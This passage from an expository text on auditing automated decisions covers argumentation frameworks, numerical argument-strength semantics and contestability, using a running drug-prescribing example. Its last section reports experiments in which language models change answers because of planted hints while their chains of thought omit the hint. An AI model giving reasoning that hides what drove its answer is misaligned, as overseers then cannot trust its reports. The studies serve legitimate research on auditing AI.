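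The type of question also indicates who can settle the dispute. Atkinson and colleagues class four of their sixteen questions as disputes about what is true, seven as disputes about what is best, and five as disputes about the language or logic the parties are using. Investigation can settle the first four. The questions about what is best, which cover side effects and alternatives, require either negotiation or someone with the authority to choose. They compare this to government, where advisers establish the facts and ministers choose between the options. An auditor of the drug decision would ask the laboratory about resistant bacteria, and ask whoever sets the hospital's policy how much kidney risk is acceptable.

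### Making the questions computable

A program can raise these questions by itself only if it has a model of where each action leads. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, adapt one from research on multi-agent systems. Each state in the model is defined by which statements are true in it. A *joint action*, which combines what every agent does at that moment, causes a transition from one state to another, and a function τ gives the resulting state. The extended model adds a function δ, which labels each transition with a plus, minus or equals sign for every value, depending on whether the transition promotes the value, demotes it or leaves it unchanged.

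Uncertainty enters as an extra agent called Nature, whose "actions" are outcomes that nobody controls. A small model of the drug case could look like this:

| Doctor | Nature | Next state | Fast recovery | Avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives drug now | Kidneys cope | Infection clearing, kidneys unharmed | + | = |
| Gives drug now | Kidneys fail to cope | Infection clearing, kidneys damaged | + | − |
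| Waits for repeat test | Either | Infection continues, kidney function known | − | + |

The program can now build arguments and objections by looking up entries. The plus under fast recovery supports giving the drug, and the minus in the second row provides the side-effect objection. The question of whether others could change the outcome applies because the same action by the doctor leads to two different states. The plus in the last row supports waiting, and the minus beside it provides an objection.

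The original scheme considers only the next state. Atkinson and Bench-Capon set out to remove this limit in *Taking the Long View*. It matters here because most of the benefit of waiting comes one step later, when the doctor knows the kidney function and can choose a safe dose. A model that stops after one step undervalues the test unless its designer includes that later benefit in the label, as in the table above.

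### When an attack succeeds

In Dung's frameworks, every attack succeeds. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon makes an attack's success depend on values, following the philosopher Chaïm Perelman's view that an argument's strength depends on the social values it advances. A value-based framework adds to the arguments and attacks a set of values, a function *val* that assigns each argument the value it promotes, and a set of *audiences*. An audience is a ranking of the values and might represent a person, a hospital or a court. Argument x *defeats* argument y for an audience if x attacks y and the audience does not rank *val*(y) above *val*(x).

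To find what an audience accepts, a program deletes the attacks that fail and applies an ordinary semantics to the rest. Take two arguments that attack each other:

- *Now*: give the drug now (value: fast recovery).
- *Wait*: wait for a repeat test (value: avoiding harm).

Without values, *now* and *wait* are deadlocked like c and d in the barcode example, and the graph gives no reason to choose between them. Two doctors with the same facts and arguments can reach different decisions because they rank the values differently. For a doctor who ranks fast recovery first, the attack on *now* fails, the attack on *wait* succeeds, and the semantics accepts *now*. For a doctor who ranks avoiding harm first, it accepts *wait*.

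Suppose the file also contains a separate objection, *risk*, that the drug may damage this patient's kidneys. It promotes avoiding harm and attacks *now*, and nothing attacks it. The doctor who ranks recovery first then accepts both *now* and *risk*, although one attacks the other. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call an argument like *risk* ineffective rather than defeated, because nobody has refuted it. The distinction lets an auditor see that the doctor gave the drug despite a valid objection, rather than after refuting it.

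Factual arguments promote a special value, truth, which every audience must rank first. If a new test shows normal kidney function, an argument based on that result defeats both *wait* and *risk* under either ranking, and both doctors accept *now*. An argument that every audience accepts is *objectively acceptable*, and one that only some audiences accept is *subjectively acceptable*. The new test changes *now* from subjectively to objectively acceptable.

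Atkinson and colleagues give a longer medical example in which a fact makes it unnecessary to rank values. Three software agents discuss a patient at risk of blood clots. The first proposes doing nothing, which is cheap, and the second proposes aspirin. The first objects that the patient has a history of gastritis, so aspirin could cause an ulcer. The second then suggests clopidogrel, which is safe for the stomach but expensive, and the agents seem to need to rank safety and cost. Then the third agent reports that a drug to protect the stomach is available, which defeats the objection to aspirin. Since the group also defers to the third agent's preference for aspirin over clopidogrel, it chooses aspirin whichever value ranks higher.

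Values also remove much of the uncertainty about which semantics to use. If no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value, an audience that ranks all the values has exactly one preferred extension. It is also the grounded extension, so a program can compute it quickly. This holds because any cycle must contain an attack from an argument with a lower-ranked value on one with a higher-ranked value, and that attack fails, which breaks the cycle. The hospital must still rank the values, but it no longer has to choose between grounded and preferred semantics.

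### What the audit record contains

A record of the decision to give the drug now would contain:

- the arguments, each with its circumstances, action, result, goal and value, and a note of who introduced it
- the attacks, each with the critical question behind it
- the ranking of values
- the attacks that failed because of the ranking
- the accepted arguments, including any ineffective objections.

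This lets an auditor tell whether a decision depended on a fact or a priority. Reversing the ranking in the example changes the decision, so the priority mattered. With more values, the auditor may want to try every ranking. In general, deciding whether some ranking makes an argument acceptable is NP-complete, and deciding whether all of them do is coNP-complete. Small cases are still easy, since five values have only 120 rankings.

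An example from Atkinson and Bench-Capon shows how useful such a record can be. A government wants to reduce road deaths and can install speed cameras, educate drivers or do nothing. Cameras reduce privacy, and education costs money. The values are life, budget, freedom and compliance with speed limits. If the government ranks them budget, life, freedom, compliance, it installs cameras. If it swaps life and freedom in that ranking, it does nothing, because it cannot afford education and will not accept cameras.

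Under the chapter's definitions, the third ranking (freedom, budget, life, compliance) would again lead the government to do nothing, because budget still ranks above life and the objection about cost still defeats the argument for education. The chapter wrongly states that this ranking leads to education. To choose education, the government would have to rank life above budget. If it also ranks life above freedom, the arguments for cameras and for education are equally strong, and the chapter favours education because that option also respects privacy. Readers can find this error because the chapter sets out every argument, value and attack.

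### Explaining a decision by its goals

Fan and Toni (2022), in *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations*, leave values out and explain decisions by the goals they meet. Their basic model consists of a set of possible decisions, a set of goals, and a table of which decisions meet which goals. They define three standards for a good decision:

- A *strongly dominant* decision meets every goal.
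- A *dominant* decision meets every goal that any of the available decisions meets.
- A decision is *weakly dominant* if no other decision meets all the same goals and more.

Suppose the hospital's goals are to start treatment today and to spare the kidneys. Giving the drug meets only the first goal and waiting meets only the second, so both options are weakly dominant and neither is dominant. If the hospital stocks a second antibiotic that does not strain the kidneys, that option meets both goals and is strongly dominant, and the other two are no longer even weakly dominant.

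A *lean* explanation gives only the decision and the goals it meets: the second antibiotic is the best choice because it starts treatment today and spares the kidneys. An *argumentative* explanation also gives the reasoning, as a dispute tree. The proponent claims that the second antibiotic is strongly dominant. The opponent objects that it must start treatment today to qualify, and the proponent shows that it does. The opponent then objects that it must also spare the kidneys, the proponent shows that it does, and the opponent has no further objection. A patient might prefer the lean explanation, but an auditor needs the tree to see which standard the system applied.

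Fan and Toni produce the trees by translating each standard into assumption-based argumentation. Each translation includes the assumption that a decision meets the standard, and the contrary of that assumption is that it does not. They prove that a decision meets a standard exactly when the corresponding argument is admissible, and that a lean explanation can be extracted from the tree. The lean explanation therefore cannot contradict the argumentative one. It may still be selective, because a weakly dominant decision can have more than one lean explanation, and a hospital could give whichever sounds better.

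The tree is more informative when a goal depends on conditions. In one of Fan and Toni's examples, a college hall in London counts as cheap because a room costs £50 a night, but this price does not apply in term time. The lean explanation of why the hall falls short lists only the unmet goal, "cheap". The tree also includes the term-time exception, which the user could dispute by checking the date.

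When several decisions are weakly dominant, Fan and Toni choose between them by ranking sets of goals, so two minor goals together can outrank a more important single one. Bench-Capon's original frameworks allow each argument only one value, but *Preference based argumentation arguments supporting multiple values* removes this restriction. In all these models, the proofs start from the completed table or ranking. If the table wrongly states that the second antibiotic spares the kidneys, both explanations will contain the error.

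### Whether answered questions amount to accountability

One can argue from these models that an institution has accounted for its decision once it has answered every critical question on the record. An accountable decision-maker gives reasons and answers challenges to them. The scheme requires the reasons, and the critical questions list the ways each reason could be wrong.

The critical questions do make disagreement more precise. Atkinson and colleagues built an online forum, PARMENIDES, that presents a proposed policy in the form of the argument scheme and lets members of the public object at particular points. One person may deny that the problem exists, another may doubt that the policy would work, and a third may reject the value it promotes. The forum stores these objections separately, so officials can see which part of the case people doubt. But collecting objections does not oblige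 anyone to act on them, and a recorded answer can be poor. The same researchers found that uncooperative users of an earlier program for two-person debates could obey all the rules and still prevent any progress.

Asking a question also differs from attacking an argument. Godden and Walton hold that asking is enough to defeat the presumption, but in an argumentation framework only arguments can attack. If a patient asks whether the drug could harm the kidneys and nobody turns the question into an argument, the prescription is accepted under the semantics as if the patient had never asked. A designer could make every unanswered question count as an attack, but then anyone could block a treatment by asking enough questions.

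No one knows whether the list of critical questions is complete. Walton's list of four grew to sixteen and then seventeen, and Atkinson and colleagues state that their 2006 scheme leaves out time, uncertain consequences, obligations and moral arguments. Hernández (2023) argues in *Disentangling Critical Questions from Argument Schemes* that tying critical questions to schemes has harmed research on argument.

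Defenders can reply that the list of critical questions is thorough relative to a model. Each part of the formal scheme has a question, and a program can check every state, action and value in the model. But if the model has no entry for the patient's other medicines, the program will never check for a dangerous interaction with them. People can ask about things outside the model, and researchers have begun to test whether language models can generate such questions too. The record should therefore state what the model covered and which questions the system checked.

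A justification can also differ from the motive. In the debating program, participants must defend the statements they commit themselves to, which may have nothing to do with what they believe. In the speed-camera example, Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider the accusation that the government really wants to save money, but leave it out of the graph because it challenges the justification rather than the action. The accusation is hard to dismiss because, in their model, the same ranking that justifies cameras by their benefit to life would justify them by their benefit to the budget if drivers kept speeding.

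An observer also cannot tell from an action alone which ranking of values led to it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Atkinson and Bench-Capon cite a finding that about half of responders reject offers below 30%. In their model, a responder may reject an offer either because they value equality or because they feel insulted and want to punish the proposer.

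The objection about motives is weaker when the framework itself selects the action. Atkinson and colleagues describe a software agent whose accepted arguments become its intentions. Changing the ranking of values can change what the agent does, so the recorded values are part of the cause of its actions. The objection still holds for a language model that chooses an action first and fills in the scheme afterwards.

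The last difficulty is that someone has to supply and rank the values. Designers usually choose them afresh for each problem, although some have started from psychological theories such as Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Defenders point out that the usual alternative, a numerical utility function the designer fixes in advance, contains the same judgements in a less visible form. People can also argue about the ranking. In an extension by Sanjay Modgil, an argument can attack an attack between arguments, so the claim that avoiding harm matters more than fast recovery is itself an argument that others can dispute.

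A visible ranking is an advantage, but it constrains the hospital only if it stays the same from case to case. In the example of *now* and *wait*, each decision has a ranking that justifies it, so a hospital that could choose its ranking after seeing the arguments could justify either one. An auditor should therefore check when the hospital set its ranking and whether it used the same one for similar patients.

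Even a fixed ranking of values does not account for the size of a benefit or harm. If fast recovery ranks above avoiding harm, an argument that a drug would save one day in bed withstands the objection that it would probably destroy the kidneys. Atkinson and colleagues describe software agents that score each outcome from −1 to 1 for how far it promotes or demotes a value. But the attacks between arguments depend only on the score's sign and the ranking of the values, so a slight benefit counts as much as a large one.

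## Formal results on graphs with numerical strengths

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) records how strong each argument is, whereas a ranking of values records only which concern comes first. A QBAF consists of a set of arguments, the attack and support relations between them, and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument. A *gradual semantics* then computes each argument's final strength from its base score and the final strengths of its attackers and supporters. To decide, a system compares an option's final strength with a threshold or with the strengths of rival options.

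In the drug case, let argument a (give the drug) have a neutral base score of 0.5. A new argument s (the guideline recommends the drug) supports a and has a base score of 0.8. Argument b (the kidney reading is low) attacks a and has a base score of 0.7. The system gives the drug if the final strength of a is above 0.5.

### The DF-QuAD semantics

A common choice of gradual semantics is DF-QuAD, from *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016). It was designed for debates such as whether the occupants or a central system should control a building's ventilation. Under an earlier algorithm, an option with very strong attackers and no supporters could have a strength of 0, then jump to a fairly high value when someone added a single very weak supporter. DF-QuAD removes such jumps. It has two steps, which Rago, Čyras and Toni,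 in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, set out as follows:

- *Aggregation.* If an argument's attackers have final strengths x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the total attack is 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ). The total support comes from the supporters in the same way. Either total is 0 if there are no such arguments.
- *Combination.* Let τ be the base score. If the attack is at least as large as the support, the final strength is τ − τ × (attack − support). Otherwise it is τ + (1 − τ) × (support − attack).

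A single attacker counts at its own strength, and two attackers at 0.5 make a total attack of 0.75. The total never exceeds 1. The second step moves the argument from its base score towards 0 or 1, and the difference between attack and support determines how far.

Nothing attacks or supports s and b, so they keep their base scores. The final strength of a is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.55, and the system gives the drug. If we add argument c, that the reading came from another patient's sample, with a base score of 0.6, it lowers the strength of b to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.28. This raises the strength of a to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.28) = 0.76. Here c only weakens b, whereas in Dung's framework it would have eliminated b.

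Without c, raising b from 0.7 to 0.9 gives a strength of 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.45, and the system withholds the drug. This reverses the decision from the first calculation, even though the arguments and arrows are the same.

### Other formulas and other answers

DF-QuAD is one of several semantics in use. Another, the *quadratic energy* semantics, adds up the strengths of the supporters and subtracts those of the attackers to get a total D. The argument's strength then moves towards 1 if D is positive, or towards 0 if D is negative, by the fraction D²/(1 + D²) of the remaining distance. A small D therefore has very little effect. The table compares the two semantics and adds a fourth case. In this case, b has a base score of 0.5 and there is a second objection, also at 0.5, that the drug interacts with another medicine the patient takes.

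| Case | Strength of a, DF-QuAD | Strength of a, quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| s at 0.8, b at 0.7 | 0.550 | 0.505 |
| The same, with c at 0.6 against b | 0.760 | 0.538 |
| No c, b at 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.495 |
| No c, two objections at 0.5 each | 0.525 | 0.481 |

The two semantics lead to different decisions in the last case. DF-QuAD combines the objections into an attack of 0.75, which is less than the support of 0.8, so the system gives the drug. Quadratic energy adds them to get 1.0, which is more than the support, so the system withholds the drug. If waiting were a separate option with a strength of 0.5, the two semantics would rank the options in opposite orders. With a threshold of 0.6, the decisions would also differ in the second case, where a hospital would give the drug under DF-QuAD but not under quadratic energy.

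Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) give an example with a wider spread in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*. A claim with a base score of 0.5 has one attacker at 0.9 and two supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. Its final strength is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under a third semantics. The paper also reports 0.62 for a fourth semantics, which would be the only result above 0.5, but the formula printed for that semantics gives 0.35.

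Each formula also gives results that look wrong in some cases. Under DF-QuAD, an argument with a supporter and an attacker that both have strength 1 keeps its base score however many attackers are added. Under quadratic energy, 102 attackers and 100 supporters, all at full strength, lower an argument's strength as much as two such attackers and no supporters. Alfano and colleagues propose new semantics that avoid both results, which gives designers more formulas to choose from.

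### Graphs with cycles

In a graph without cycles, a program can compute every strength in one pass, starting from the arguments that nothing attacks or supports. In a graph with cycles, it has to start from the base scores and update all the strengths repeatedly until they settle. Suppose c and d attack each other, and d, the argument that the barcode on the sample matches this patient, has a base score of 0.6. Under DF-QuAD, c and d both settle at 0.375, which leaves b at 0.44 and a at 0.68, so the system gives the drug. In Dung's framework, the same dispute over the sample left the grounded extension empty, so an auditor could see that the question was unresolved. Under DF-QuAD, the auditor sees a fairly high strength for a and has to look further back in the graph to find that its main defence is contested.

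The strengths do not always converge. If c and d both have a base score of 1, their strengths switch together between 1 and 0 with each update, so their final strengths are undefined. In *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*, Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018) proved that all well-behaved semantics with separate aggregation and combination steps converge on graphs without cycles, but that none based on adding up strengths converges on every graph.

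One remedy is to limit how much attackers and supporters can change an argument's strength. Potyka (2018) found in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* that stronger guarantees of convergence then require final strengths to stay closer to the base scores. Potyka's alternative is to let strengths change continuously instead of in jumps. In the example, c and d would then both settle at 0.5. This has worked in all known cases of divergence, but to reproduce the result, an auditor must know which version the system used.

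### What the axioms guarantee

Researchers compare these semantics by axioms, which are general properties that a semantics either has on every graph or lacks. Several of them let a reader predict part of a result without doing the arithmetic:

- *Stability.* An argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score.
- *Balance.* An argument whose attackers and supporters have the same strengths also keeps its base score. If b were at 0.8, like s, the final strength of a would be 0.5.
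- *Monotonicity.* Raising the base score of an attacker never strengthens the argument it attacks, and raising that of a supporter never weakens the argument it supports.
- *Directionality.* An argument can affect only those that it can reach by following the arrows.

DF-QuAD and quadratic energy satisfy all four, but they guarantee monotonicity only when a single path connects the two arguments. With several paths, one argument may help an option along one path and harm it along another. DF-QuAD also lacks some stricter properties, such as weakening, which requires an argument to end below its base score whenever the attack on it is stronger than the support. DF-QuAD violates weakening when an argument has several attackers at full strength. Quadratic energy satisfies all twelve axioms in the comparison by Alfano and colleagues.

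A designer can easily lose these guarantees. Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, describe a system in which language models argue over how to label industrial data and a human reviewer can change the arguments. The system's formula passes every score through an S-shaped function, which turns a base score of 0 into a strength of 0.50 and a base score of 1 into 0.73, even for an argument that nothing attacks or supports. An argument that its assessor considers worthless therefore still has some influence. Akhtar and Freeman point out that adding or removing an argument can affect the result more than a modest change in its score.

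### Which argument mattered most

A final strength of 0.76 does not show how much each argument contributed to it. Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, compare four ways of measuring this:

- *Removal* deletes the argument and records how much the result changes.
- *Intrinsic removal* first deletes the attacks and supports on the argument, so that it measures the argument at its base score.
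- *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, average the effect of adding the argument over every order in which the arguments could enter the graph.
- *Gradients* measure how fast the result changes when the argument's base score changes slightly.

For the drug case with s, b and c, where the final strength of a is 0.76, they give these results:

| Argument | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Shapley value | Gradient |
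|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (guideline) | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| b (kidney reading) | −0.14 | −0.35 | −0.245 | −0.20 |
| c (wrong sample) | +0.21 | +0.21 | +0.105 | +0.35 |

c adds 0.21 if b is already in the graph and nothing otherwise. Since b comes before c in half of the possible orders, the Shapley value of c is 0.105. Shapley values therefore rank b above c, the reverse of the ranking by removal. A report that names "the second most important reason" is incomplete without the method used to rank the reasons.

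The four methods have different properties, and none has all the properties the researchers wanted. Shapley values add up to the total change in an option's strength on every graph, here from 0.50 to 0.76. The intrinsic removal values also add up in this example, but not in every case. Removal correctly predicts the effect of deleting an argument, and the gradient correctly predicts the effect of slightly adjusting its score. Kampik and colleagues show that removal and the gradient can give values with opposite signs. In their example, an argument e strengthens one supporter and two attackers of an option. The option has a strength of about 0.37 with e and 0.5 without it, so e is harmful according to removal. Yet raising e's score further strengthens the option, because the combined effect of the two attacks is already close to its maximum while the support is still growing.

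Scoring arguments one at a time can also miss a reason. If two guidelines both support the drug with a strength of 1, then under DF-QuAD deleting either one changes nothing, so the removal-based measure gives each a contribution of zero, even though deleting both could reverse the decision. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) extends these measures from single arguments to sets.

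### Explaining a change or a choice

An auditor may also want to know why a system changed its mind. Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2024), in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, explain why two options swapped places after an update. Suppose waiting is an option with a fixed strength of 0.5. At noon b has a base score of 0.9, a has a final strength of 0.45, and the system prefers to wait. By evening a doctor has lowered b to 0.7 and the laboratory has added c at 0.6, so a stands at 0.76 and the system gives the drug. The paper defines three kinds of explanation:

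- A *sufficient* explanation is a set of changes that would have caused the swap without the others. Lowering b would have been enough (a would have reached 0.55), and so would adding c (0.72).
- A *counterfactual* explanation is a sufficient set whose reversal would also undo the swap. Here it has to contain both changes, since reversing only one still leaves a above 0.5.
- A *necessary* explanation is a set from which at least one change had to happen. Here too it consists of both changes, since neither was indispensable on its own.

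If the auditor finds that the laboratory's report was wrong, the counterfactual explanation shows that withdrawing c would not by itself restore the noon decision.

People who ask why a system chose one option often want to know why it chose that option over a particular alternative. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) answers this by subtracting each argument's contribution to the alternative from its contribution to the chosen option. In the paper's simplified medical example, a graph links symptoms to diagnoses and diagnoses to treatments. Antiviral therapy ranks first with a strength of 0.36, and antibiotics have a strength of 0.24. The possibility of asthma counts against both treatments about equally, so the difference between its two contributions is close to zero. Among the symptom-level findings, a positive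 PCR test (a test for the virus's genetic material) most favours the antiviral over the antibiotic.

The same paper tests whether contrastive explanations can expose a bias. The researchers took records of criminal defendants with low, medium or high risk ratings and raised the rating of about 70% of the African-American defendants in the low and medium groups. They trained a small neural network on the altered data and translated it into a QBAF. For one defendant rated medium, race had the smallest influence of the eight inputs on the strength of "medium", but the largest in the contrastive explanation of why the rating was medium rather than low. Over 141 such defendants, the average rank of race by influence rose from 5.2 to 2.6 when the explanation was contrastive.

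This is good evidence that an ordinary explanation can obscure a decisive factor, but weaker evidence that auditors would discover an unknown bias this way. The researchers had planted the bias, and they selected the 141 cases by changing only the defendant's race and checking that the rating fell to low, a test that exposes the bias without a graph.

### Contesting a result by changing the numbers

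Contestability can be stated as the mathematical problem of finding a change to the numbers that produces the result a person wants. In *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) look for changes to base scores that put the options in a desired order, and prefer those with the smallest total change. The user specifies which scores may change. In the drug case without c, a doctor who thinks the system should wait could get that result by raising b's base score from 0.7 to just over 0.8. Once c is in the graph, no base score for b is high enough, because c limits b's final strength to at most 0.4. The doctor would have to lower s from 0.8 to below 0.28, or dispute c as well as raising b.

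Some challenges have no solution. If none of the adjustable arguments has a path to the options, changing them has no effect on the options. A challenger also cannot reverse the order of two antibiotics that have exactly the same attackers and supporters, unless the antibiotics' own base scores can change. In other cases it is hard to tell whether a solution exists. On randomly generated graphs, a search program nearly always succeeded when it could change every score, but not when it could change only some of them. A failure may mean that no solution exists or that the program missed it, so a system should not tell an applicant that a decision cannot be challenged just because the search failed.

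Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, keep the base scores fixed and change the weights on the arrows. Each weight is between 0 and 1, multiplies the strength that passes along its arrow, and represents how relevant one argument is to another. For graphs without cycles, they prove that every strength between a computable minimum and maximum is attainable. Their program reached its target in all the generated graphs they tested, though they had chosen targets they knew were attainable.

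In the drug case with c, the attainable range for a is 0.15 to 0.90, so someone who controls the weights can justify either decision without changing an argument or a base score. The theorem shows that a challenge can succeed, but an institution could use the same program to make its graph fit a decision it had already made. Either one still has to give a reason for the new weight, and an audit record should contain that reason and the old and new weights.

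### What a base score means

All these results take the base scores as given, but researchers do not agree on what the scores measure. Kampik, Potyka and colleagues describe a base score as the initial credence in an argument or its importance. A score of 0.7 for b could mean that the kidney reading is probably correct, or that kidney damage would be serious. A near-certain but minor risk and an unlikely but disastrous one could receive the same score, and the formula would treat them alike.

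A final strength of 0.76 does not mean that 76 out of 100 such patients should receive the drug, although the scores lie between 0 and 1 like probabilities. DF-QuAD's aggregation formula is the same as the formula for the chance that at least one of several independent events happens, but arguments are often not independent. If someone enters the guideline's recommendation twice, once from the guideline and once from a textbook that quotes it, the total support rises from 0.8 to 0.96. In the case without c, this raises the strength of a from 0.55 to 0.63, although the second entry adds no new information.

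Akhtar and Freeman say openly that their strengths are "comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities". In their worked example, the system must decide whether an air-conditioning fault comes from a drifting sensor or a loose damper linkage. The sensor explanation initially scores higher, at 0.907 to 0.839. A reviewer then rejects one argument, because it rests on a service bulletin that doesn't cover this unit, and adds another. These changes lower the sensor's score to −1.016. Akhtar and Freeman chose the base scores to make the case contested. They also note that two of the arguments for the sensor come from the same warranty claim, so correlated evidence can inflate a score. The example shows that anyone can recompute the decision, which is all they claim for it.

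One way to give the scores a firmer basis is to derive them from people's preferences. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026) converts a user's ranking of the arguments into scores. In its example, a robot feeding a patient must choose a pace. With every argument scored at 0.5, fast feeding wins 0.505 to 0.500. If the user ranks safety first, then relaxation, then enjoyment, one suitable set of scores makes slow feeding win 0.54 to 0.45.

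A ranking is easier to give than a set of numbers, and a patient can understand and dispute it, but it does not determine the numbers. In the drug case with two objections, suppose the doctor ranks the guideline above both objections and ranks the objections equally. Scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 fit that ranking, and the result under DF-QuAD is to give the drug. Scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 also fit it, but the result is to withhold the drug. Civit and colleagues let users mark some preferences as much stronger than others, which narrows the choice, but a designer still has to set the range of the scores and the size of the gaps between them.

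Defenders of QBAFs can reply that many decisions do not depend on exact scores. With c in the graph, the system gives the drug for any score of b, and for any score of s above 0.28. Without c, an increase of just over 0.1 in b reverses the decision. An auditor can calculate these margins and send close cases to a doctor, but the margins are informative only if the auditor knows how much the scores would vary between assessors, or between runs of the language model that supplies them. Akhtar and Freeman recommend a written scoring rubric, independent assessors, and a comparison of several semantics on cases with known answers, but they have not yet done any of these.

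## Experiments on whether written chains of thought report the real reasons

Researchers have to test by experiment whether a chain of thought is connected to the answer that follows it, because no theorem establishes the connection. They alter the prompt or the chain and see whether the answer changes.

### Hint tests

In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In the drug case, they could add a line to the file saying that a senior consultant favours the drug. If the system then switched from withholding the drug to giving it, but its chain discussed only the infection and the kidney reading, the chain would have left out the probable reason for the switch.

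Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023. They attributed an answer to an authority, or arranged worked examples so that the right answers followed a pattern, and found that models' answers shifted while their chains never mentioned the cause. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a chain's length does not indicate that it is complete.

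Young ran a larger version on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. The five text-based hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

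The kind of hint mattered too, as did the method of deciding what counts as an acknowledgement:

| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
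| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The judge model assessed whether the chain depended on the hint to reach its answer. The phrase search accepted any chain with wording such as "professor believes" and passed only the remaining chains to a panel of three other models. The professor hint has the second-lowest rate under the judge model but the highest under the phrase search and panel, probably because many chains mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. An auditor reading such a chain would learn that the opinion was in the prompt, but not that it determined the answer.

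Rates from different experiments are therefore hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier 39%, and Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Answers can also change by chance. Young's sixth hint only moved the target answer to the top of the list, and 186 answers changed in nearly 6,000 runs. If about as many changed by chance in the earlier-conversation test, the hint had no influence in more than a quarter of that test's 650 cases, and a chain of thought that left it out in those cases would have been accurate.

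All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers. Young cites a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the chains acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If other models behave similarly, an auditor who examines only mistaken decisions will overestimate how much the chains disclose.

Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less than someone who reads the chain. In the companion study *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for keywords separately in the chains and the answers of 10,506 responses that had followed a hint. Keywords appeared in both places in 32.4% of cases, only in the chain in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. In an extreme case, 93% of the chains from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B contained a keyword, but none of its 819 answers did. The figures for chains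 are probably too high, because the keywords include "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which a long chain can easily contain for other reasons. The gap is still large enough that an audit record should keep the whole chain as well as the explanation given to the user.

### Perturbation tests

Researchers can also keep the prompt fixed and cut, corrupt or reword the chain to test whether the answer depends on it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 chains for each question.

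Researchers first cut each chain of thought after every sentence and asked the model for an answer at that point. The full chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. In the easiest of these sets, the model scored 96% with or without a chain, so the chain mostly accompanied answers the model could already give.

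An auditor can't judge how much a chain of thought influences a model's answers by how much it improves accuracy. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, writing a chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the chain more than in any other task except algebra.

Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into chains of thought, and in one example the mistake clearly shaped the answer. The question states that 30% of a fictional population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model used the false figure to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

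Two further tests supported the view that models use the reasoning they write. Replacing the chain with a row of dots did not improve accuracy over having no chain, so the benefit does not come merely from having more text to process. Accuracy stayed about the same when the chain was reworded, so the exact phrasing does not explain the benefit either. But on most of the tasks, larger and more capable models depended less on what they had written.

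Difficulty may explain much of the variation between tasks. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took chains that had led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table gives the share of these continuations that ended in a wrong answer, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets:

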